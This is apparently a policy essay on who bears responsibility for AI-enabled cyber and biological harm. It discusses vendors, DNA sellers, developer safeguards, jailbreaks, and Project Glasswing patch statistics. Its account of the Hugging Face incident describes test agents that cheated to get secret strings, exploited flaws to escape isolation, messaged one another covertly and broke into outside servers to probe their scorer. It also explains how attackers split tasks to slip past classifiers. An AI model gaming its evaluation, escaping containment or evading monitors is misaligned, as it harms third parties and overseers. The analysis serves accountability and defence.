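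A moral objection is that the formula lets a company weigh its own savings against other people's safety. *The Domain of Torts* argues that courts don't allow this when the benefit is purely private and the company imposes a risk that its victims don't impose in return, and that they weigh costs and benefits only when the activity benefits the public. Providing software for hospitals plausibly benefits the public, but shipping it a month early to beat a competitor is harder to defend on that basis.

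### Why vendors don't do it anyway

Without a duty to protect others, a vendor might not write a fix that would cost $200,000 and avert $60 million in losses, because those losses would fall on other people. Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them isn't the one who suffers.

Banking offers a good example. In the United States, a bank generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless it could show that the customer was cheating. British banks usually got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Their staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously, so they became careless.

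Buyers don't correct the problem, because they can't tell secure software from insecure and won't pay extra for security they can't verify, so vendors do better by adding features and shipping early. The review is twenty years old, but a town choosing a firewall today still can't see how many flaws it contains.

Rosenzweig (2013), in *Cybersecurity and the Least Cost Avoider*, discusses a series of articles by Jane Chong, who found that software makers generally take too few precautions. He notes that users don't take enough either. Vendors therefore can't count on users to make up for their own lack of precautions.

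### The criminal's free choice

Vendors can argue that they aren't responsible for the harm when an intruder exploits a flaw in their software, because the intruder chose to attack. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig, quoted in Lawfare's *Bad Code*, complain that the software industry blames skilled criminals and careless users instead of admitting to poor testing and design.

The reply has some support in tort law, which Musser says disfavors duties to prevent harm by third parties, especially when the defendant would not be liable for carelessly causing the same harm itself. If a vendor owes nothing when its faulty update costs a shop a day's sales, it would be odd to make the vendor pay when a criminal causes the same loss by exploiting a flaw in the update.

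But a free choice can be predictable. A landlord who leaves the street door broken can expect a burglar sooner or later, and may have to protect tenants for that reason. Vendors can expect attacks too. Firewalls exist only because people try to break in, and the companies that signed the August letter can hardly claim to be surprised by attacks they warned about. The attacker remains fully responsible even if the vendor also had a duty to provide protection.

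A vendor may foresee that someone will attack its product without foreseeing how. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) imagine a toolmaker that builds an AI agent for authorised security testing and gives it the best available safeguards. Later, someone connects the agent to a more capable model, which gets around the safeguards. They argue that there is little basis for blaming the toolmaker if it couldn't reasonably have predicted this. Likewise, a vendor whose product was well made by the standards of 2015 may deserve no blame for shipping it with a flaw. But once the vendor learns that attackers can use the flaw, it no longer has that excuse for leaving it unfixed.

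### The developer that made attacks cheaper

Vendors can also argue that AI companies are responsible. A factory that dumps waste in a river should pay for the clean-up, and an AI developer whose model makes break-ins easier has arguably imposed a similar burden on everyone with old software. The obvious reply is that the flaw came first, and that the model would have had nothing to exploit if the vendor had done its job. The pollution comparison can also be used against vendors. Anderson and Moore liken insecure machines to air pollution, because the people who connect them to the internet don't bear all the consequences.

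Calabresi offers a way to think about whether vendors owe this protection. He asked why people automatically treat a collision between a car and a pedestrian as a cost of driving, when it is equally a cost of walking, since the accident requires both. Asking which activity came first doesn't help, because people walked long before they drove, and nobody thinks this makes pedestrians responsible for car accidents.

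A more useful question is what the model changed. Suppose the yearly chance of attack in the invented example was 0.1% before the model appeared, so the expected loss was $10 million. The $200,000 fix would have averted $6 million of that loss, so the vendor already owed it to its customers and can't reasonably ask the developer to pay for it.

But suppose the vendor has no cheap fix and would have to redesign the product for $20 million, again protecting 60% of operators. Before the model, the redesign would have averted only $6 million in losses, so the vendor could reasonably decline. Now it would avert $60 million. The vendor still has to do the work, because nobody else can, but it has a good argument that the developer should help pay.

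The pollution argument is therefore strongest for precautions that AI has made necessary. It is unclear what share of all precautions these make up. CISA and the NCSC both say that recent AI-assisted attacks mostly use familiar weaknesses, many of which vendors and operators should have fixed anyway. Attackers can also choose among several models, including open-weight ones, so it may be hard to say which developer should pay.

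### Harm that nobody intended

Most of these arguments assume that someone is at fault. Floridi uses the term "distributed moral responsibility" for people's answerability for harms that result from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. He starts from the bad outcome, identifies everyone whose actions helped cause it, and holds each of them fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Anyone who can show that they were not involved is excused, and others may bear less responsibility if they had little power to prevent the outcome. The aim is more to prevent harm than to assign blame. People who know beforehand that they will all have to answer for the result have a reason to be careful and to watch one another.

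Floridi's approach doesn't quite fit an ordinary cyberattack, because the attacker intends harm. It fits the Hugging Face break-in better, since OpenAI was only running a test. OpenAI, the vendors of the faulty software and whoever leaked the credentials would all start out fully responsible under this approach. The Dutch cases suggest then asking who could most easily have prevented the break-in. That was most likely OpenAI, since it designed the test and had reduced the models' safeguards.

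Floridi admits that his approach can be unfair to people who could have done nothing, though he thinks public warning reduces the unfairness. He also worries that cautious people will do most of the work while reckless ones rely on them. That could easily happen in software, where a conscientious maintainer might give up a project for fear of blame while a careless one carries on. Holding everyone fully responsible also leaves open how to divide the cost among them.

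### A seller of DNA

A company that makes synthetic DNA usually ships what the customer ordered. If someone uses that DNA to make a pathogen, the product wasn't defective, so the argument that vendors are responsible for flaws they ship doesn't apply. The seller still contributed by supplying a material the attacker needed. If it did anything wrong, it was sending the DNA without checking the order or the customer.

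The argument from capacity is much stronger because the seller can refuse an order before it ships. *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse* (Edelman, 2010) makes a similar point about the internet, where users suffer considerable fraud that system operators could prevent or reduce.

A single DNA seller can't protect everyone, however, because a customer it turns away can try another. Anderson and Moore compare this kind of problem to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. The city is only as safe as its laziest family, and adding families makes it less safe. A software vendor can fix its own product whatever its competitors do, but a careful DNA seller may achieve little unless the others are careful too, which is a good reason for the same rule to cover all DNA sellers.

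Fairness supports including the cost of screening in the price of DNA, since sellers and honest customers both benefit from the trade. It is less helpful on compensating victims, because an engineered pandemic would mostly harm people who had never bought DNA, and the losses would far exceed what any seller could pay.

Hand's formula is hard to use here because the possible loss is vast and the probability is unknown. Suppose, in another invented case, that a $20 check on each order would reliably prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. The check would be worth doing if more than one order in 50 billion would otherwise lead to disaster. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the result depends mostly on what the person using the formula already believed. A cheap check is easy to justify this way, but the formula can't be used to determine how much more a seller should spend.

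The criminal's free choice is a weaker excuse for a DNA seller than for a software vendor, because the seller deals directly with customers and may be able to spot suspicious ones. The argument that AI developers should pay is also weaker for biological misuse than for cyber misuse, at least for now, because nobody has shown that AI has made a biological attack much easier, and DNA sellers had reason to check orders before today's AI models existed.

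## Which duties stay with the developers of AI models?

A company can repair its own firewall, but it can't stop an AI model from helping attackers. Only the model's developer can test the model before outsiders have it, train it to refuse, monitor what people ask it to do, decide who gets access, and withhold it from release. The developer also has to keep the model from doing damage while running it internally before release. How well developers do this matters to vendors, because any attack that gets past the developer's safeguards will target a vendor's product.

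### Deciding what is too dangerous to release

Large developers publish "frontier frameworks", which set out the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards or restrict a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the thresholds for hacking that the Forum's members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had set by January 2026. Most members check whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and whether it can complete a whole attack without human help.

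Some thresholds are much easier to check than others. Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a corporate-scale network that is fully patched and has strong logins. Testers could build such a network and run the model against it. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which leaves nearly everything to the company's judgement. The Forum acknowledges that its members have no agreed meaning for words such as "significant". It also notes that the frameworks mostly concern unskilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups. This omission is odd because Anthropic believes that a state sponsored the group GTG-1002.

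Developers often test a model three times: without safeguards, to see what it can do; with safeguards, to see what they prevent; and again close to release, in case later training has added abilities. They use hacking puzzles, simulated networks, attacks by hired experts and trials that compare people with and without AI. Each method has weaknesses. For example, a puzzle's solution may have been in the model's training data, and simulated networks usually lack defenders. Developers also equip their models with different tools, so their results are hard to compare. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of evidence would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

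A more basic problem is that a test shows only what the testers got the model to do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound, since somebody with better tools or more money may get further. AISI's finding that models progress further with larger computing budgets supports this. The paper calls on developers to publish results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and to test open-weight models especially hard before release because they can't control those models afterwards. These disclosures would also help vendors, because a firewall company deciding how quickly it must be able to patch needs to know what the developer didn't try.

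Withholding a model is the bluntest safeguard. In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them. The government lifted the directive less than three weeks later, after its own researchers tested the safeguards.

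Riegler and colleagues point out that there was no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 on which a jailbreak scores 0 if public tools give an equivalent result. The episode also shows that safeguards against hacking are hard to design, because reading code and fixing its flaws is what vendors want these models for.

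### Refusals, filters and checks on users

Developers usually put several safeguards on a released model. They start by training it on examples of good answers, including refusals, and then rewarding it for the kind of answer they prefer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this training changes how a model behaves without removing the underlying ability, so a jailbreak or further training can make that ability accessible again. Methods for removing the dangerous knowledge itself are still largely experimental.

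Developers also use classifiers, programs that check each request and response and can block those that look dangerous. An attacker can get past them by splitting a malicious job into harmless-looking steps, as GTG-1002 did, or by spreading it across several accounts. Developers therefore monitor accounts over time for suspicious patterns, such as a rapid series of increasingly specific questions about one exploit. But human review of these patterns is slow, and honest researchers can produce the same ones.

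The remaining safeguard is to check who the users are. A developer can release a model to vetted security professionals first and widen access later, and trusted access programmes work on the same principle. But people can fake credentials, and a small organisation may lack the staff to get through the vetting. This particularly affects unpaid maintainers and small utilities, which need the help most.

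Filters can also hinder defenders. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and that defenders should have a capable model ready before an attack. The incident suggests that developers have a duty to give defenders a quick way to prove who they are, preferably before an emergency.

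It is hard to measure how well refusals work. Riegler and colleagues had five copies of a small model make 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Automated grading counted 61% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read the responses counted as successes and found usable harmful content in 46% of all the attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. The automated grading had often counted Claude's refusals as successful attempts when they followed the requested format.

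That zero depends on the judgement of one person, who kept no record of individual decisions. Three other automated graders, using a published scoring guide, put Claude's rate between about 2% and 12%. All three still scored GPT-4o far worse, so the difference between the models seems real. A vendor that chose a model using the first set of figures would have badly misjudged that difference.

### Whoever assembles the system

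Often one company trains a model and another builds the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, memory and instructions. Riegler and colleagues argue that the ability to attack belongs to the model and its harness together, so the model's developer can't fully measure or control it alone. They think each party should be responsible to the extent that it actually controls the system, as long as it can foresee what the system will do. Whoever builds the harness should therefore have a duty to find out what the whole system can do.

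They tested the first step on a program of about 550 lines in which they had planted nine flaws. A very small model, with a harness that included pattern-matching rules and hand-made test inputs, found all nine. When they removed the hand-made parts, the same model pointed to two of the vulnerable lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers had revised the harness through five versions, testing it on the same nine flaws, and conventional tools handled almost all of the task. The experiment shows that a good scanner can make a weak model look capable, but it reveals little about the strongest models.

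The researchers also cite a better test, AgentFlow, which compared harnesses while keeping the model the same. The model completed between 20% and 80% of 89 tasks, depending on the harness. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and the browser's vendor confirmed all ten.

Still, the model matters a great deal, as the gap between older and newer OpenAI models on AISI's hardest range showed. Riegler and colleagues didn't vary the size of the model in their harness, and they don't claim that systems matter more than models. Their evidence supports giving the harness builder a share of the duty, but it doesn't much reduce the developer's share.

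The principle that responsibility follows control seems sound, and it resembles the reasoning in the Dutch case of the three cyclists. The principle also applies to many vendors. A security company that builds an automated attack-testing product on OpenAI's model decides which tools the product can use and which networks it can reach. The company can't rely only on OpenAI's tests of the model, because OpenAI didn't test that product.

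One objection is that building a good harness takes expertise, so withholding the best models from the public would still stop the typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues answer that governments worry most about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can use a harness once somebody publishes it. ARTEX supports the second point.

Another objection is that attackers will ignore any such duty. The researchers agree, and they place the duty only on people who report or rely on measurements of capability, such as evaluators, companies that build on models, and buyers. They leave regulators to decide who pays when a harness causes harm. The proposal is therefore narrower than the idea behind it and would do little about attackers who assemble their own tools.

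ARTEX's creator had complete control over the program until publishing it and very little afterwards, so a careful assessment could have helped only before publication. Riegler and colleagues also had to decide whether to publish their own attack software. They released it openly but left out the harmful responses they had collected. They argued that the software adds little to what attackers can already do, and that independent testers shouldn't need an AI company's permission.

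### How much time safeguards buy

A developer's safeguards protect people only from attackers who need that developer's model. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, attackers can train away its refusals and run it without monitoring. The safeguards' value to vendors therefore depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the best restricted ones.

The gap between the release of a leading model and an open-weight model that matches it may be short. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cite early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 may match the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models at cybersecurity. Hugging Face was already using GLM-5.2 in mid-July, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Peter Haigh's forecast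 that open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra in 2027 allows for a gap of a few months to more than a year.

These estimates are loose and depend on which tasks people compare. An open-weight model might equal a restricted one at finding flaws in a piece of code and still fail at a 15-hour attack on a network. Skill at finding flaws matters most to a vendor whose code is public, while skill at long network attacks matters most to an operator with many connected machines.

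Ji and Lohn conclude that controlling access can only be a temporary solution and that the only long-term one is to invest in defence. They are probably right about the long term, but delaying attackers by a few months can be very useful. Suppose a vendor needs two weeks to write a patch and its customers need another six to install it. A three-month delay would let most of them finish before attackers had a comparable model. The same delay would hardly help the maker of a pump controller that can't receive updates, because replacing the controllers could take years. Safeguards help most when vendors can already fix their products quickly, and vendors still need to make those fixes.

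A DNA seller can't rely on developers' safeguards for long. If someone can get advice from a downloaded model, checking their order is one of the few chances left to stop them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI's own agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke out of a test without anyone telling them to. This differs from the usual account of misuse, in which a criminal uses a developer's released model to attack a vendor's product.

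In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach a software package service that OpenAI ran using a product from the vendor JFrog. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that product to reach the internet, and they used the service to leave one another messages.

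OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some others refused and wrote that it was unethical.

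Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents soon worked out the secret strings by cheating, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how agents obtained the strings, so the attack didn't even help them cheat. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

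If responsibility follows control, OpenAI bears most of it, as it did under Floridi's approach. OpenAI also had reason to foresee trouble. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to find the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the package service. Staff repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

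Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. It published its account on 16 July without knowing who the attacker was. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion had ended.

OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses for paying customers. In later experiments, it found that its production instructions and harness could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during this test. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and it had improved its monitoring with what it learned from this attack. Even so, monitoring looks like the kind of precaution that Hand's formula would require. OpenAI had to turn off the filters that block hacking to measure how well the model could hack, but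 that did not justify running the test without monitoring the agents' reasoning.

JFrog and Hugging Face also had a duty to repair flaws in their own products, and OpenAI reported one of JFrog's flaws to the company on 6 July. But neither vendor could have known what OpenAI was running, so those flaws don't reduce OpenAI's share of the responsibility by much.

Afterwards OpenAI put risky code in more isolated environments, with two separate network barriers, and cut back internet access. It now requires the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol to be monitored when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or testing. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other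 agents. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Hugging Face closed the routes the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also tightened the controls on its servers. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

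OpenAI's changes may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the changes work. OpenAI chose the dates that the METR and Redwood researchers could examine, excluded its planned fixes from their review, and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that next time METR wants to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. That seems reasonable, because only the developer can contain its agents and other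 companies suffer when it fails.

### Platforms on both sides

Hugging Face was a victim, but it also distributes open-weight models that other people might misuse. Cloud platforms can likewise be both attacked and used to attack others. During the July attack, an agent took over a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal, which gave it a base for later attacks.

A platform's duties depend on what it controls. A cloud company that runs a model for its customers can watch how they use it and close an account. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility*, a set of recommendations from May 2026, argues that organisations that deploy powerful models are often best placed to notice misuse, and that they should monitor for it, act on it and share what they learn. This advice also applies to Microsoft's own cloud business.

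A site that only offers files for download has much less control. It can inspect uploads and remove dangerous files, but, as with ARTEX, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

Like other vendors, both kinds of platform also have a duty to secure their own systems, which can be difficult when their business is accepting files from strangers. The July intruder got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that the company's servers processed automatically. Hugging Face concluded that platforms have to treat uploaded data and models as a main route of attack.

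### Who should organise the defence?

Microsoft wants developers to work with governments on risk assessments before release, and then to give access in stages. It also asks them to plan for the flaws their models find, so that each report reaches someone who can fix it and people don't receive more reports than they can handle. This is fair because a developer that uses a powerful model to find flaws in other people's code creates much of the repair work. Microsoft knows the problem as a developer, a vendor and a cloud company, but it also has a commercial interest in its recommendations, which include "trusted cloud environments".

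Ji and Lohn accept that AI companies bear responsibility for cyber defence, especially against threats their own technology creates, but don't think they should coordinate national defence alone. Models can find flaws and write patches. It is harder to make sure a patch works and then install it on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run all the time. Ji and Lohn also complain that the US government cut resources at CISA and left AI companies to fill the gap. In their view, companies want to limit their liability and protect their reputations, which is a different aim from protecting a country.

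The objection has practical merit. An AI company can end a free programme when its priorities change, and it has no authority to make a water utility install anything. Governments can require action and pay for it over many years, although the cuts at CISA show they don't always do so.

In a survey, AI experts also gave the most responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts answered over three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable.

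The survey is useful evidence that few experts would let developers pass all responsibility to others. It is less helpful for dividing responsibility between a developer and a software vendor, because the researchers defined it as a mixture of who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure would let the harm happen. When a firewall is faulty, those can be different parties.

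## Does giving vendors a model before its release make software safer?

Government institutes such as AISI test models before release to find out what harm they could do if misused. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in May that CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, had agreed to do this with unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. Software vendors with early access instead use a model to find flaws in their own products, so that they can fix them before attackers have anything as capable. Anthropic arranged both kinds of testing for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's tests could show that the model was dangerous without fixing flaws in any vendor's software.

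There is good evidence that vendors find more flaws when they have such a model. It is much less clear how many of those flaws they fix, how much of the benefit depends on having the model early, and whether having it prevents any attacks.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and let them scan open-source code as well as their own.

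Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. Without credits, the model cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Of the cash, $2.5 million went to two programmes that help maintainers, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Credits are useful for finding flaws, but fixing them still takes people's time.

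Partners first worked under confidentiality agreements they had requested, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*. Anthropic relaxed the agreements in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings with regulators and the public "at their own discretion".

In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each first had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, which include companies in power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing to Power Grids, Hospitals, and Water Systems* reports that the *Financial Times* identified a few, including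 NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

### What the partners found

Anthropic claims in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

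Mozilla's result is more informative because it is a count of repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) notes that Mozilla ran the model before releasing that version. The forecast adds that many of the flaws the model finds are 10 to 15 years old, so some of the 271 were probably in versions of Firefox that people were already using. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 have been fixed, so they could include flaws that partners haven't fixed and perhaps some that they haven't confirmed.

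Several large vendors have been releasing far more fixes. Oracle moved its main security updates from quarterly to monthly. Microsoft, one of the launch partners, fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October and attributed the number to AI, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). By mid-November it had released more than 5,100 fixes in 2026, compared with about 100 a month on average the year before, Hackaday reports.

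Those are completed fixes, so they are better evidence than a count of findings. But Microsoft has access to many AI models, and its total doesn't show how many of these flaws Mythos Preview found. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Oracle and Mozilla. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the recent increase, but warns there may be other causes.

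### From a suspicion to a patch

Much more is known about what happens to flaws in open-source code, because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes running totals. Its models first flag a suspected flaw, called a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and someone checks whether a fix already exists. The project's maintainers then get a private report. They may reply, write a patch and publish a warning.

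Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send them its raw findings without the outside check. Anthropic does so, which means some of the flaws it has reported may not be real.

A vulnerability found in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, was patched. Mythos Preview built an exploit for it that would have let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake banking site could have looked genuine. Repairing that flaw may have done more good than repairing hundreds of minor ones, a difference that a count of repaired flaws can't show.

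Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and noted that "disclosed" there means reported to maintainers, not made public. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the figures for the other stages on that date, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
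|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed, mostly by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

In May, maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws reported to them, as far as Anthropic knew, and by November they had patched about 12%. As a share of all candidate flaws, the figures are 0.4% and 1.7%. Both calculations are correct, but the second counts thousands of unchecked suspicions as unpatched flaws.

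The May figure was higher for serious flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported and classed as high- or critical-severity.

Some of the reported findings are not among the confirmed ones, because not every report goes through the full review. In November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone directly to maintainers, and only 1,862 had been fully reviewed. More than 4,000 confirmed findings therefore hadn't led to a reviewed report. Some were duplicates or already known flaws, but Anthropic says that many real ones are waiting because it and its partner firms lack the capacity to report them.

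### How many fixes are missing?

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers still had most of the usual 90 days to respond. Some fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches using Claude and probably misses a few. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer applies to the early reports, since all 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by late August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no known patch after more than five months. Some of the reports were presumably false alarms or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without an outside check, and any silent fixes would lower the unpatched share further. But these seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

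Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compared the dashboard's running totals with Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. By November the counts were 629 and 217. The ledger may simply lag behind, because Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure period ends. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that nobody checked it properly.

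He also found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. An earlier VulnCheck analysis described a flaw in OpenSSL, another widely used cryptography library. The security firm AISLE had discovered and fixed it well before Anthropic's report. So more fixes have probably been made than Anthropic knows about, but some of the flaws it found would have been fixed without it.

Press coverage has also mixed up the denominators. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 5,276 valid, unique entries in the November ledger and says that "almost 13%" of them, or 4,866, had gone to maintainers. But 4,866 is 92% of those entries and 13% of the 37,966 candidates. The article also says the 217 fixes are less than 0.5% of the candidates, but they are about 0.6%.

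### Can outsiders check the findings?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was troubled by how little Anthropic had released. He called the data "fishy" and complained that the company was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it can still publish better statistics, and it has published more of them since June.

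The ledger partly addresses this problem. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches. This makes it very hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding undetected. But a matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was real or serious, or that the list is complete.

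The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix. Anthropic also lowered its total of reported flaws in November, after discovering that many duplicated its other findings. The 94.2% doesn't cover the unchecked reports sent directly to maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. He concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity.

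Severity ratings are another weak point. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high- or critical-severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their code, but they may also have some reason to play down its flaws. The outside firms don't share that reason. By May they had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them.

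If the partners' count of 10,000 serious flaws relies on similar ratings, the true number could be several thousand lower, which would still be a lot. Even Garrity, in Resilient Cyber's *The bottleneck was never finding the bugs*, says he doesn't dispute that the discoveries are real.

### Would a public model have done as well?

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His post includes no comparison to support this, and one of his readers noted that without the data, his claim is as hard to prove as Anthropic's.

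Two months before Glasswing, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, which it was releasing to the public, had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model had standard analysis tools but no special instructions. The closest to a direct comparison comes from Mozilla, which found less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 as in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview. The choice of model may not explain the whole difference, because Mozilla was scanning a different version of the browser and may have learned to use such models better between the two searches or spent more on the second.

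Anthropic's open-source totals combine findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models, so they don't show how Mythos Preview compares with the others. A proper comparison would give several models the same code, tools and budget, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This would cost little compared with the $100 million in credits.

The best evidence for public models comes from Anthropic. In May it said that customers of Claude Security, a product for scanning a company's own code, had used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Whether flaws get fixed therefore seems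 to depend heavily on who owns the code, perhaps more than on which model found them.

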